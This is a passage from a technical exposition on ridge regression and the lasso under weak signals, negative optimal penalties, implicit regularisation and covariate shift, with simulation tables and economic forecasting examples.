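Economic data often look like the first case. In *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, Shen and Xiu (2025) collected more than 20,000 values of R², the share of variance that a regression explains, from 2022 papers in leading journals. A quarter of the values were below 9.7% in economics and below 5.8% in finance. Journals probably favour high values, so typical signals may be weaker still.

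Zhouyu Shen and Dacheng Xiu call a signal weak if no method can do much better than the zero predictor. More precisely, the ratio of the zero predictor's excess error to that of the best possible predictor, which uses the true distribution of the coefficients, must approach one as the sample grows. They prove that this happens when ‖β‖² shrinks toward zero and p/n does not, within some limits on how fast ‖β‖² shrinks. The definition allows most coefficients to be exactly zero, so it does not favour ridge by requiring every regressor to matter.

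By this definition, the error ratios of the best-tuned ridge and lasso also approach one, so ratios cannot distinguish the two methods. Shen and Xiu therefore take the difference between each method's error and the zero predictor's, and divide it by the square of the signal strength. With this scaling, a gain of the size derived above does not vanish in the limit.

On this scale, ridge with a suitable penalty predicts better than setting every coefficient to zero. This extends the earlier calculation to correlated regressors and to observations correlated over time. OLS, and the minimum-norm perfect fit when p exceeds n, predict worse than zero coefficients do, by a margin that grows without bound.

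The lasso never predicts better than the zero predictor on this scale, whatever its penalty. With a small penalty it does much worse, and as the penalty grows its error falls toward that of the zero predictor, so the best-tuned lasso reduces to the zero predictor. Missing true signals doesn't make the lasso worse than the zero predictor, which misses them all, but the irrelevant regressors it selects add noise. Shen and Xiu say the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, also does worse than ridge here, although they omit the proof.

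They also examine the extreme case of a single nonzero coefficient. If that coefficient is small enough, the lasso almost certainly fails at any penalty to beat an estimate of zero for every coefficient, while some ridge penalty beats zero with a probability of at least one-half. The ridge result is modest because it requires only that the noisy measurement of the nonzero coefficient has the right sign, which would happen half the time by luck. The analyst also might not be able to find the penalty that works.

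### Choosing the penalty when the signal is weak

The best ridge penalty grows without limit as the signal fades, at a rate that depends on the unknown signal strength. Earlier proofs for cross-validation assumed that the analyst searches a fixed range of penalties, but any fixed range eventually excludes the best one. Shen and Xiu prove that *K-fold* cross-validation, which splits the data into K parts and predicts each part from the others, still works if the observations are independent. The ratio of the chosen penalty to the best one approaches one, and the loss from not knowing the best penalty becomes negligible even compared with the tiny gain over predicting zero.

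Success will look unimpressive to a forecaster. Define the *out-of-sample R²* as one minus the squared error of the forecasts on new data divided by that of the zero predictor. For the best ridge fit with uncorrelated regressors of equal variance, it is approximately

(n/p) × (population R²)².

With 500 observations, 300 regressors and a population R² of 5%, the out-of-sample R² is only about 0.4%. A low out-of-sample R² therefore does not mean the regressors contain almost no information.

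Such a small gain is also hard to verify. With σ² = 1, the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors on a new observation has a mean of ‖β‖⁴/γ and a standard deviation of about 2‖β‖²/√γ. In this example, the expected gain would reach two standard errors only after roughly 3,500 new observations.

Forecasters usually know of some strong regressors, such as the previous value of the outcome. Shen and Xiu show that their ridge result carries over to this case if the penalty applies only to the remaining regressors. The benchmark is then the ordinary regression on the strong regressors instead of the zero predictor.

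### The simulations

Shen and Xiu simulated 1,000 samples for each of several designs, each sample with 500 observations and 300 regressors, and chose the penalties by ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the median difference from the zero predictor's error on their scale, with the middle half of the results in brackets. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Nonzero coefficients | Population R² | Ridge | Lasso |
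|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | −0.50 (−0.99 to −0.13) | 0 (−0.13 to 0.52) |
| 80% | 5% | −0.54 (−0.92 to −0.17) | 0 (0 to 0.98) |
| 20% | 50% | −0.30 (−0.38 to −0.23) | −0.41 (−0.51 to −0.33) |

When the signal was weak, ridge predicted better than always predicting zero in more than three-quarters of the samples, while the lasso's median improvement was zero. In 36% to 40% of these samples, cross-validation set all the lasso's coefficients to zero. When the signal was strong and fairly sparse, the lasso predicted better than ridge. In further simulations with as few as 2% of the coefficients nonzero, ridge again did better than both the lasso and always predicting zero once the signal was weak enough.

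Under the limit theory, the best possible ridge result in these designs is about −1.08, so the median gain was only about half of what was possible. In the first row, that gain is about 4% of the zero predictor's excess error and about 0.2% of its total error. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) reuses the weak-signal design with 0.6 regressors per observation. In that design, ridge with leave-one-out cross-validation clearly beat OLS, especially at low R², and did slightly better on average than ridge with a penalty chosen to limit the worst-case error.

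Shen and Xiu found a similar contrast among more flexible methods. At a population R² of 5%, a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data, usually beat a prediction of zero. *Boosted trees*, which add one small tree at a time to correct the remaining errors, did not. On average, the forest used all 300 regressors and the boosted trees used only 28. Small neural networks usually beat zero with a ridge-type penalty on their weights and did clearly worse with a lasso-type penalty. The suggested explanation is that boosting selects variables much as the lasso does, but this is a conjecture because there is no proof for these methods.

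### Six economic data sets

Shen and Xiu then compared the methods on six data sets, two of which cover stock returns. The table shows the out-of-sample R² in percent, relative to a simple benchmark such as the average of past outcomes. For industrial production and property rulings, it also gives results against a stronger benchmark.

| Outcome | Ridge | Lasso | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
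| US stock market, annual | 0.80 | −12.19 | 1.30 | −14.21 |
| Individual US stocks, monthly | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| US industrial production | 15.29 | 15.40 | 25.04 | 16.44 |
| The same, against its own past values | 3.49 | 3.69 | 9.08 | 1.11 |
| Economic growth in 90 countries | 6.58 | −14.58 | 9.03 | 1.28 |
| Murder rates in US states | 0.48 | −1.01 | −1.75 | −5.07 |
| Court rulings on seized property | 26.27 | 20.37 | 27.69 | 16.44 |
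| The same, with two known predictors | 1.89 | −3.43 | 2.86 | −6.45 |

OLS had a negative R² in every row, as low as about −14,700% for the court rulings. Ridge beat the benchmark in all eight rows and beat the lasso in six. The lasso was slightly ahead in the other two, both for industrial production.

Whether a signal counts as weak depends on what the forecaster already knows. The 138 regressors for the court rulings predict well when the benchmark is a simple average, but most of that success disappears when the benchmark includes two obvious predictors: the number of appeal decisions in a circuit and year, and an indicator for circuits with no cases. The remaining regressors then add 1.89% with ridge and nothing with the lasso.

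Several of these differences are uncertain. For the murder rates, Shen and Xiu repeated the test on 104 splits of the data, and the R² of ridge averaged 0.48% with a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. The splits share most of their data, so the average is less precise than it would be with 104 independent splits. In the growth data, a few extreme splits caused most of the lasso's failure, and without them its R² was −0.56%. A well-tuned lasso should have an R² of roughly zero or higher, so the very negative values must partly reflect badly chosen penalties. For the murder rates, the random forest predicted worse than the benchmark despite using many regressors, which does not fit the pattern.

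### Where selection wins

If a few regressors have strong effects and the rest have none, selecting those few can predict better than shrinking all the coefficients evenly by any amount. The most direct method is *best subset selection*, which tries every set of k regressors and keeps the one with the lowest training error. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) tested it on 40 observations of 60 regressors, five of which had an effect. Subset selection predicted best when the signal was strong, but ridge seemed to be best when the signal had half the variance of the noise.

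Mazumder and colleagues explain the failure by considering the case in which no regressor has any effect. The subset that fits the training data best is then the one that fits the noise best, so it predicts worse than any other subset of the same size. They propose selecting a subset and also shrinking its coefficients. In the tests, this method predicted about as well as the better of ridge and the lasso at low SNR, and it used fewer regressors than the lasso.

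Under older theory, best subset selection and the lasso counted as optimal for sparse problems at any signal strength. That theory was based on the worst case over coefficients of every size, which occurs when the signals are strong. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, first limit the signal strength. They let k of the p coefficients be nonzero, where k is a vanishing share of p, and measure the typical size of those k in noise standard deviations.

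When the size of the nonzero coefficients, measured in noise standard deviations, tends to zero, ridge with the penalty γ/SNR is optimal. Even its small gain over the zero predictor, which shrinks with the square of the signal strength, is the best possible. For moderate sizes, a form of elastic net is nearly optimal. The lasso and best subset selection are effective only when the size is well above √(log(p/k)), where k of the p coefficients are nonzero. As a rough guide, selection has a lower limiting error than the zero predictor when the nonzero coefficients exceed √(2 log(p/k)) noise standard deviations, which is about 2.7 for 25 nonzero coefficients among 1,000.

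Simulations with 500 observations and up to 1,000 regressors showed the same order, with ridge best at low SNR, the elastic net at intermediate SNR and the lasso at high SNR. Wang and colleagues also found that when the noise is large, fitting ridge and keeping its largest coefficients identifies the regressors with truly nonzero coefficients better than starting from the lasso, even though ridge itself sets nothing to zero.

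Abadie and Kasy estimated the errors of ridge, the lasso and pretesting for three published economic studies. Ridge did best for the effects of US neighbourhoods on children's later earnings, which showed no sign of sparsity. Pretesting did best for the reaction of arms manufacturers' share prices to conflicts in countries under embargo, where most effects were close to zero and some were clearly positive. The lasso did best for a flexible wage equation.

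### Are economic data sparse?

The lasso's poor record in some economic data could mean that many regressors matter. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tried to measure how many do, using six data sets, most of which Shen and Xiu later reused. In their model, each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution. They estimated both q and the variance of that distribution from the data, so the model can handle many regressors by dropping some, shrinking them all, or combining the two.

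Only the murder rates gave a clearly sparse result. In the other five data sets, the model put more weight on larger values of q, combined with heavier shrinkage, and the data gave little information about which regressors belonged in the model. Giannone and colleagues concluded that economic data often appear sparse only because researchers use methods that assume sparsity.

Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to an earlier version of the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*. They reran the model on five of the data sets and found that it often included regressors whose estimated coefficients were spread evenly around zero. In the stock market data, two such regressors had inclusion probabilities of 44% and 46%. They also added two columns of random numbers to each data set. The model included these columns less than 4% of the time for the murder rates, but between 12% and 21%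 of the time for industrial production and the court rulings. When they replaced the normal distribution for the coefficients with one that allows more large coefficients, the model selected fewer regressors.

This weakens the case that most regressors matter, but it hardly affects the forecasts, because a regressor with a coefficient near zero changes a prediction very little whether or not the model includes it. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) reports a similar dependence on assumptions in models that forecast several economic series from the past values of all of them, where the priors that favoured sparsity also gave the sparsest results.

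Shen and Xiu's theory also explains the lasso's failures by weak signals, whether the signal comes from many regressors or a few. Ridge predicting better than the lasso is therefore not evidence that many regressors matter. The murder data may look sparse only because the signal is weak. In Giannone and colleagues' own simulations, the estimates of q tended to cluster near zero when the regressors explained only 5% of the variance. In Shen and Xiu's test, ridge still had a little predictive power on the murder data, which it achieved by giving small weights to nearly all the regressors.

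Sparsity also depends on how the analyst writes down the regressors. If only the sum of 50 regressors matters, the model has 50 nonzero coefficients in the original variables, but just one if the sum itself is a regressor. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023) warns that estimates based on sparsity can change when researchers rewrite their control variables in an equivalent form. The problem is more serious for estimating a single causal effect than for prediction, where the analyst cares about average performance and can measure it on a test sample. Rotating the regressors does not change ridge predictions, because it leaves ‖b‖² unchanged, but changing their units can.

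## 2019 to 2026: when the best penalty is zero or negative

The best ridge penalty is always positive when the signal is, on average, equally strong in every direction. When regressors outnumber observations, least squares can fit the training outcomes exactly, including their noise, so a penalty seems most necessary there. Large neural networks also often fit their training data exactly, and they still predict well. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2022, first circulated in 2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues studied how such exact fits predict in linear regression, where they could calculate the error. Some regressions turned out to need no penalty, and for others the best penalty is negative.

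### Double descent

An *interpolator* is a fit with zero training error. When p exceeds n, gradient descent started from zero converges to the interpolator with the shortest coefficient vector. The table gives limiting excess errors for uncorrelated regressors with σ² = 1 and an SNR of 5. "No penalty" means OLS when γ is below one and the shortest interpolator when γ is above one.

| γ = p/n | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
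|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | 3.47 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Without a penalty, the error grows without bound as γ approaches one, then falls as γ increases past one. In neural networks and other flexible models, the error often falls as the model grows, rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data, and then falls a second time. This pattern is called *double descent*. In linear regression, only one coefficient vector fits the data exactly at the peak, and it usually has to be very long to fit the noise. With more regressors, many vectors fit exactly, and the shortest of them gets shorter as regressors are added.

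In this example, the second descent lowers the error only to 3.47, at γ = 1.8. The error then climbs toward 5, the error of the zero predictor. When the SNR is one or less, the interpolator is worse than the zero predictor at every γ above one.

Tuning the penalty removes the peak. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved this for uncorrelated, normally distributed regressors, with any coefficient vector and any sample size. In the earlier formula for the excess error of tuned ridge, each principal direction contributes σ²/(ns + pσ²/‖β‖²), where s is the sample variance along that direction. Another observation never lowers any of the values ns, so it cannot raise any contribution. But the paper also gives a counterexample, with non-normal regressors and uneven noise, in which more data makes even tuned ridge worse.

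### Sixty-four rats and 3,116 genes

In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) used the activity of 3,116 genes in 64 rats to predict ten clinical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly performed best in cross-validation. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements. For four others, a penalty close to zero did almost as well as the best one.

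They tried only positive penalties on these data, so the rat data are evidence for a best penalty near zero but not for a negative one. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, later tried the opposite of shrinkage on the same data, multiplying the interpolator's coefficients by a factor above one, and found no benefit.

The negative penalty came from a simulation with 64 observations of 1,000 regressors. Every pair of regressors had a correlation of about 0.09, all the coefficients were equal, and the signal had ten times the variance of the noise. The best penalty was λ = 0.48 with 50 regressors, turned negative at about 600, and was −2.3 with all 1,000.

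### The penalty nobody chose

To see how data can supply their own penalty, write the ridge coefficients in the equivalent form

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column for each observation, and the penalty adds nλ to its diagonal. When p exceeds n, setting λ = 0 gives the coefficient vector with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data exactly.

Now add q columns of pure noise, Z, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance v. XXᵀ then becomes XXᵀ + ZZᵀ. Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of q squares, which is close to qv. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of q products that average zero, so its typical size is only √q·v. When q is much larger than n, ZZᵀ is therefore nearly qv times the identity matrix, and the interpolator gives the original regressors the coefficients

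Xᵀ(XXᵀ + qvI)⁻¹y.

These are the ridge coefficients for a penalty of

h = qv/n,

the total variance of the noise regressors divided by the number of observations. This effect is called *implicit ridge regularisation*.

The noise regressors' coefficients help to fit the training outcomes exactly, but on a new observation their many small contributions nearly cancel out. Kobak and colleagues proved that, as q grows with qv fixed, the coefficients on the real regressors and the predictions converge to those of ridge regression. In a simulation with 50 real regressors, adding about 200 noise regressors with a suitable variance brought the error very close to that of the best ridge fit.

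An analyst who wants a certain total penalty must subtract h from it. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives the best explicit penalty for k uncorrelated real regressors among many noise regressors. In the notation used here, it is

λ = kσ²/(n‖β‖²) − h.

Suppose there are 100 observations, 50 real regressors and 100,000 noise regressors with variance 0.0001 each, so that the hidden penalty h is 0.1. With an SNR of 10, the best total penalty is 0.05. The hidden penalty already exceeds that, so the best explicit penalty is −0.05. With a weaker signal, at an SNR of 0.1, the best total penalty rises to 5. The hidden penalty is only 2% of that total, and the best explicit penalty is 4.9.

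### Strong and weak directions

Principal directions with low variance can have the same effect as pure-noise regressors, which real data rarely contain. Tsigler and Bartlett (2023) separate a few strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. According to Zhao's summary of their theory in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026), the tail acts like a ridge penalty on the strong directions, and cancelling that penalty can require a negative λ.

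In the simulation by Kobak and colleagues, one direction has a variance of 101 and contains the whole signal. The other 999 directions each have a variance of 1, so the hidden penalty is about 999/64, or 15.6. The interpolator keeps only about 87% of the coefficient in the strong direction.

The risk formula of Patil and colleagues gives the limiting excess errors for this design. The second row of the table has the same regressors and noise, but the signal's variance is 100 times smaller.

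| Signal variance (σ² = 1) | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 0 | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.3 | 0.243 | 0.257 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 0.024 | 0.082 | 0.1 |

The best penalty for the strong signal is negative, but it reduces the excess error by only about 5% compared with no penalty, whereas a large positive penalty reduces it by 70% for the weak signal. The best penalty becomes negative when the signal has about five times the variance of the noise. This corresponds to a population R² of 83%, which few economic forecasts approach.

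The interpolator does well in the first row because fitting the noise in 64 outcomes spreads it over 999 weak directions, which adds only about 64/999 of σ² to the excess error. This is called *benign overfitting*.

The formula for isotropic signals, pσ²/(n‖β‖²), fails badly here. In the first row it gives a penalty of 158, which would produce an excess error of about 4.0. The formula assumes that the average direction matters as much as the strongest, but in this design all the signal lies in the strongest direction.

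### Conditions for a negative penalty

When new data follow the same distribution as the training data, the best penalty can be negative only if there are more regressors than observations. A negative best penalty is more likely when the signal lies mostly in high-variance directions and noise is low.

With fewer regressors than observations, OLS is unbiased. A negative penalty enlarges its coefficients, which adds both bias and variance and so makes predictions worse. With more regressors than observations, the interpolator is biased toward zero. A negative penalty can remove some of that bias, but it also increases variance.

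Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, worked out the sign of the best penalty for p greater than n when signal strength consistently rises or falls with the variance of the direction. The best penalty is negative if signal strength rises with variance and there is no noise, and positive if signal strength falls with variance. They also found that zero or negative penalties can be best in some small neural networks.

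Many signals fit neither pattern, and Patil and colleagues give a more general condition. Let sⱼ be the population variance of the regressors in principal direction j, and αⱼ the true coefficient there. The explicit and hidden penalties together act as a total penalty μ, which solves

μ = λ + (μ/n) Σ sⱼ/(sⱼ + μ).

Shrinkage then removes a fraction wⱼ = μ/(sⱼ + μ) of the coefficient in direction j. By their risk formula, the best λ is negative if p exceeds n and

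(Σ sⱼαⱼ²wⱼ² + σ²)/(Σ sⱼαⱼ²wⱼ³ + σ²) > (Σ sⱼwⱼ²)/(Σ sⱼwⱼ³)

for every μ above its value at λ = 0.

The fraction wⱼ is smallest in high-variance directions, so changing the square to a cube reduces those terms the most. This makes the left side large when the signal lies in those directions. More noise moves the left side closer to one, and the right side is always above one, so the condition fails when there is enough noise. For the table's design at λ = 0, the right side is 1.07, and the left side is 1.14 for the strong signal and 1.001 for the weak one.

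The condition also covers signals that are only partly concentrated in high-variance directions. In one example, half of the coefficient vector's squared length lies in the direction with the largest variance and half in the direction with the smallest. With ten regressors per observation and a signal variance about 80 times that of the noise, the best penalty is still negative.

It is unclear how often real data meet these conditions. Kobak and colleagues point out that regressions on only the highest-variance directions predict well in many data sets with far more regressors than observations. This suggests that signals often lie in those directions, but not that noise is low enough. Hastie and colleagues describe a plausible source of such signals, in which the outcome depends on a few hidden factors and every regressor is a noisy measurement of them. As regressors are added, the measurement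 errors average out. In their calculations, the interpolator's error keeps falling as γ rises above one, and with enough regressors the best penalty is zero.

### Near the lower limit

A negative penalty λ = −ν multiplies the unpenalised coefficient in a direction with sample variance s by

s/(s − ν).

This factor grows without bound as ν approaches the smallest nonzero sample variance, which sets the lower limit for stable negative penalties. In *A Ridge Too Far*, Kim and Oh (2025) give a bound on the coefficient vector's length that doubles when the distance to this limit halves. They therefore search for a penalty only at some fixed distance from the limit.

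The limit differs from sample to sample, so a negative penalty that works in one sample can produce enormous errors in another. Kobak and colleagues repeatedly drew 64 images of handwritten digits and predicted the digit's value from 2,000 random nonlinear features of each image. In the 80 of 100 samples with the lowest limits, the best penalty was on average about −1.25. In the other 20, the error became enormous as the penalty approached each sample's limit, and the highest of these limits was about −0.6. Averaged over all 100 samples, the error fell steadily only until the penalty reached about −0.55.

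Negative ridge also stretches coefficients most in the weakest directions. In the simulated design, λ = −2.3 raises the coefficient in the strong direction by about 2% and the coefficient in the weakest sample direction by 36%. All of the signal is in the strong direction, so most of the stretching amplifies noise, which is why the gain in the table is so small.

### Stretching without a negative penalty

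Freeman avoids the problem by multiplying all the interpolator's coefficients by the same factor c. The best c is the slope from regressing new outcomes on the interpolator's predictions, which Copas studied. This slope is usually below one for OLS, but here it can be above one because the hidden penalty can shrink the predictions too much. In the strong-signal simulation, the best c is about 1.13, and it reduces the excess error from 0.257 to 0.121, a far larger reduction than any negative penalty gives. In the weak-signal simulation, the best c is about 0.56, so it shrinks the coefficients as usual.

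Freeman's theory covers normally distributed regressors whose number grows much faster than the number of observations. If the signal is concentrated enough in strong directions, the best c reduces the interpolator's error by a fixed proportion, in some cases even as the ratio of signal to noise variance goes to zero. This is possible because the noise is spread over ever more weak directions. The reduction is relative to the interpolator's error, however, and a positive penalty may do better than the best c when the signal is weak.

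An analyst can estimate c from a small held-out part of the data. On the handwritten digits, the best multiplier had slightly lower error than the best negative penalty (p = 0.03), and both had lower error than the plain interpolator. On a leukaemia data set with 248 samples and 12,625 gene measurements, negative ridge did at least as well as the multiplier.

A single multiplier cannot correct several strong directions at once if their variances differ, since the hidden penalty removes a larger share of the coefficient where the variance is lower. Zhao proposes *negative-shifted gradient descent* for this case. It starts from b = 0 and repeats the step

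b ← b + η[Xᵀ(y − Xb)/n + νb],

where η is a small step size. The first term in the brackets improves the fit, and the second stretches the current coefficients. With a large ν the coefficients would eventually grow without bound, so the procedure stops early. After a total time t (the number of steps times η), the factor in a direction with sample variance s is

s(1 − e^{−(s−ν)t})/(s − ν),

which stays finite even where s equals ν. High-variance directions build up fastest, so with a suitable stopping time they end up stretched while the rest are still shrunk. In the simulated design, Zhao's recommended values are ν = 117 and t = 1/101. They stretch the strong direction by 15%, almost exactly cancelling the hidden penalty, and keep only about a quarter of the coefficient in a typical weak direction. No stable negative penalty can cancel the hidden penalty here, because the lower limit is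 about −8.7 and the hidden penalty is about 15.6.

For a model in which all strong directions share one variance and all weak directions share another, Zhao proves that the error is at most proportional to the ratio of the weak variance to the strong one. With any stable negative penalty, the error is at least proportional to the square root of that ratio. If the ratio is 0.0001, its square root is 100 times larger, although the constants in front also matter. These results assume normally distributed regressors, and Zhao's supporting experiments are simulations. In practice, one would choose ν and the stopping time using a held-out sample, and Zhao proves that this choice is nearly as good as the best candidate pair.

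Kim and Oh use the term "negative regularization" differently, to mean lowering the penalty from a cautious positive starting value. Their theory assumes that the sample covariance matrix is invertible, which requires at least as many observations as regressors, and that much of the signal lies in weak directions. Ordinary ridge then removes too much of the signal, and they derive conditions under which lowering the penalty reduces the error. The lowered penalty can still be positive, so the result is compatible with the theorem that rules out a negative best penalty when p is below n.

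### How much shrinkage remains

Even when the best penalty is negative, the best estimate can still be smaller than the truth on average. In the simulated design with the strong signal, the total penalty μ is 14.8 when λ is zero. The best negative λ lowers it only to about 12.3, so the coefficient in the strong direction is on average 89% of its true value instead of 87%. Freeman's multiplier raises this average to about 99%, which is still slight shrinkage, as we would expect from the James-Stein argument.

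With the weak signal, the best total penalty is about 53, and the coefficient in the strong direction shrinks to about two-thirds of its true value. About 16 of that total comes from the data, and the analyst has to add the other 37.

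## 2021 to 2025: when new data follow a different distribution

The penalties described so far are suited to new data that resemble the training data. Forecasters often have new data that differ, as when one hospital uses a model that another hospital fitted to its own patients. Covariate shift changes how the regressors vary but not their coefficients, and it often leaves the best penalty unchanged. Regression shift changes the coefficients, and the best penalty always changes when the effects become generally weaker or stronger.

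### Covariate shift as a change of weights

Take the principal directions of the training regressors, and let direction j have sample variance sⱼ and true coefficient βⱼ. The ridge coefficient in that direction has an expected squared error of

(sⱼσ²/n + λ²βⱼ²)/(sⱼ + λ)².

Suppose the new regressors have variance tⱼ in direction j and are uncorrelated across directions. The excess error on new data is then the sum of these terms, each multiplied by tⱼ. The new distribution affects the excess error only through these weights, so an error in a coefficient matters more when the new data vary more in that direction.

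The term for direction j is smallest at λ = σ²/(nβⱼ²), by Hoerl and Kennard's calculation. The weight tⱼ multiplies the whole term, so it does not change the minimizing λ. The best penalty for each direction therefore depends on the size of its coefficient but not on how much the regressors vary in that direction, in either the old or the new data.

Covariate shift changes how much each direction counts toward the prediction error. This can change the best λ when the coefficients differ in size, because a single λ is then a compromise between directions. If all the coefficients have the same size, every direction has the same best penalty, so reweighting the directions doesn't change it.

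### Two regressors

Suppose two regressors are uncorrelated and have variance one in the training data, their coefficients are 1 and 0.1, and σ²/n is 0.1. The first coefficient alone would call for a penalty of 0.1, and the second for a penalty of 10. The excess error is

(0.1(t₁ + t₂) + λ²(t₁ + 0.01t₂))/(1 + λ)²,

and the best compromise is λ = 0.1(t₁ + t₂)/(t₁ + 0.01t₂). The table compares three sets of new data with the same total variance.

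| New variances | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 0.20 | OLS | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no shift) | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 and 1.9 | 1.68 | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.2 | 0.119 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.2 | 1.90 |

In the second row the new data vary mostly in the regressor with the small coefficient. The estimate of that coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.32, three times its true value, so most of what it adds to the forecast is noise. Keeping the training penalty of 0.20 gives nearly twice the smallest possible error, which is worse than ignoring both regressors. In the third row the variation shifts toward the regressor with the well-estimated coefficient, and keeping the old penalty raises the error very little.

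Guarding against a shift that doesn't happen can increase the error even more. If an analyst sets λ to 1.68 and the new data follow the same distribution as the training data, the error is 0.425 instead of 0.167, because the heavy penalty removes most of the one large effect.

Separate penalties of 0.1 and 10 would be best under all three distributions, and the error in the second row would be only 0.026. To assign them, however, the analyst would need to know which coefficient is the small one.

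When the training variances differ as well, the best single penalty is

λ = (σ²/n) / (weighted average of the βⱼ²), with weights tⱼsⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)³.

This is close to the fixed-point formula of Timmermans and Alvarez, whose weights contain sⱼ² instead of tⱼsⱼ. The best penalty falls when covariate shift moves weight toward directions with large coefficients and rises when the shift moves weight toward directions with small ones.

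### When the shift does not matter for tuning

Patil and colleagues prove the general version of the equal-coefficient case. If the signal is isotropic, the penalty that minimises the expected error, averaged over the random coefficients, is

λ = γ/SNR = pσ²/(n‖β‖²)

under any covariate shift, even if the analyst may also choose negative penalties. The result holds for finite samples as well as in the limit. In the proof, the derivative of the expected error with respect to λ equals λ‖β‖² − pσ²/n times a positive number. The distribution of the new regressors affects that number, and therefore how much a wrong penalty costs, but it cannot change where the derivative is zero.

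The Bayesian argument for Dobriban and Wager's result leads to the same conclusion, because the posterior mean gives the best predictions at any values of the regressors, including values that were rare in the training data.

Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which uses only the training data, therefore still estimates the right penalty. Patil and colleagues note this but add that isotropic signals may be unrealistic. The result is also an average over coefficient vectors, and any particular vector is stronger in some directions than others. With hundreds of coefficients, these chance differences mostly average out, unless the new data vary mainly in a few directions.

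The best penalty may stay the same while the forecasts get much worse. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give an exact formula for OLS with normally distributed regressors:

excess error = σ² p/(n − p − 1) × average of tⱼ/sⱼ,

where sⱼ is now the population variance in the training distribution. Without a shift the average is one. Suppose half the directions have variance 1.9 and half 0.1, and in the new data the two halves swap. The average of tⱼ/sⱼ is then about 9.5, so the excess error of OLS rises more than ninefold, although the total variance of the regressors has not changed.

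Ridge suffers less. For an isotropic signal, the excess error at the best penalty is ‖β‖² times the average of tⱼμ/(sⱼ + μ), where μ is the total penalty, explicit and hidden. With one regressor for every two observations and σ² = 1, the swap has these effects:

| SNR | Best λ, before and after | Ridge before | Ridge after | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.1 |

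OLS has an excess error of 1 before the swap and 9.5 after it at both signal strengths. Ridge's excess error stays below the zero predictor's throughout, but ridge loses most of its advantage after the swap. This happens because the new data vary in the directions where the training data contained little information, and no choice of λ can supply that information.

### Random features

In *random feature regression*, analysts pass the regressors through one layer of a neural network with fixed random weights, then fit ridge regression to the layer's outputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues worked out the limiting error of this method under covariate shift, for normally distributed regressors and an isotropic linear signal.

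If the number of random features grows much faster than the number of observations, and the total variance of the inputs does not change, the best penalty is again the same under every covariate shift. It is proportional to

σ² − ω,

where ω depends on the shape of the nonlinear function in the network and the overall scale of the inputs. The nonlinearity adds scatter to the features, which works like the hidden penalty that noise regressors create in linear regression. When the noise variance is below ω, the hidden penalty is already too large and the best explicit penalty is negative. The total is always the positive penalty that suits linear ridge regression on the inputs.

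With fewer features, the result no longer holds. Tripuraneni and colleagues studied a case with two observations per input, equal signal and noise variance, and training data in which a fifth of the directions have variance 4 and the rest 0.25. They tuned the penalty once for the training distribution and once for the shifted one. When there were fewer features than observations and the shift moved variance toward the weak directions, the penalty tuned for the shifted distribution was far larger. The two penalties were close once features clearly outnumbered observations, and at about two features per observation they were almost equal for every shift tested. Tripuraneni and colleagues do not explain why.

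When the shift was severe, tuning the penalty for the training data also brought back a form of double descent, in which the error rose and then fell as the number of features grew. The peak was no longer at the point where the model can first fit the training data exactly. Adding features never raised the error when the penalty was tuned for the shifted data.

Choosing the number of features requires less care. When there is no penalty and there are more features than observations, the error under a given shift is a linear function of the error on the training distribution as the number of features varies. The slope is never negative, so the number of features that works best on the training distribution also works best after the shift. With fewer features than observations, the relation is far from linear.

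### Unequal coefficients and the sign of the penalty

Patil and colleagues study when covariate shift can make the best penalty negative, for fixed coefficients that need not be equal. This never happens with fewer regressors than observations, because a negative penalty then adds both bias and variance, whatever weights the new data put on the directions. It also never happens when the new regressors are uncorrelated with equal variances, because the prediction error then depends only on how accurate the estimated coefficients are.

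With more regressors than observations, a shift can reverse the sign. Suppose the training regressors are uncorrelated with variance one, a case in which the best penalty without a shift is always positive. Let tⱼ be the variances of the new regressors in their own principal directions, t̄ their average, and βⱼ the coefficients in those directions. The best penalty is negative if

Σ tⱼβⱼ² > t̄[‖β‖² + σ²(γ/(γ − 1))³].

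Dividing both sides by t̄‖β‖² makes the condition easier to read. The left-hand side becomes the average new variance in the directions that contain the signal, relative to the average over all directions. This ratio must exceed

1 + (γ/(γ − 1))³/SNR.

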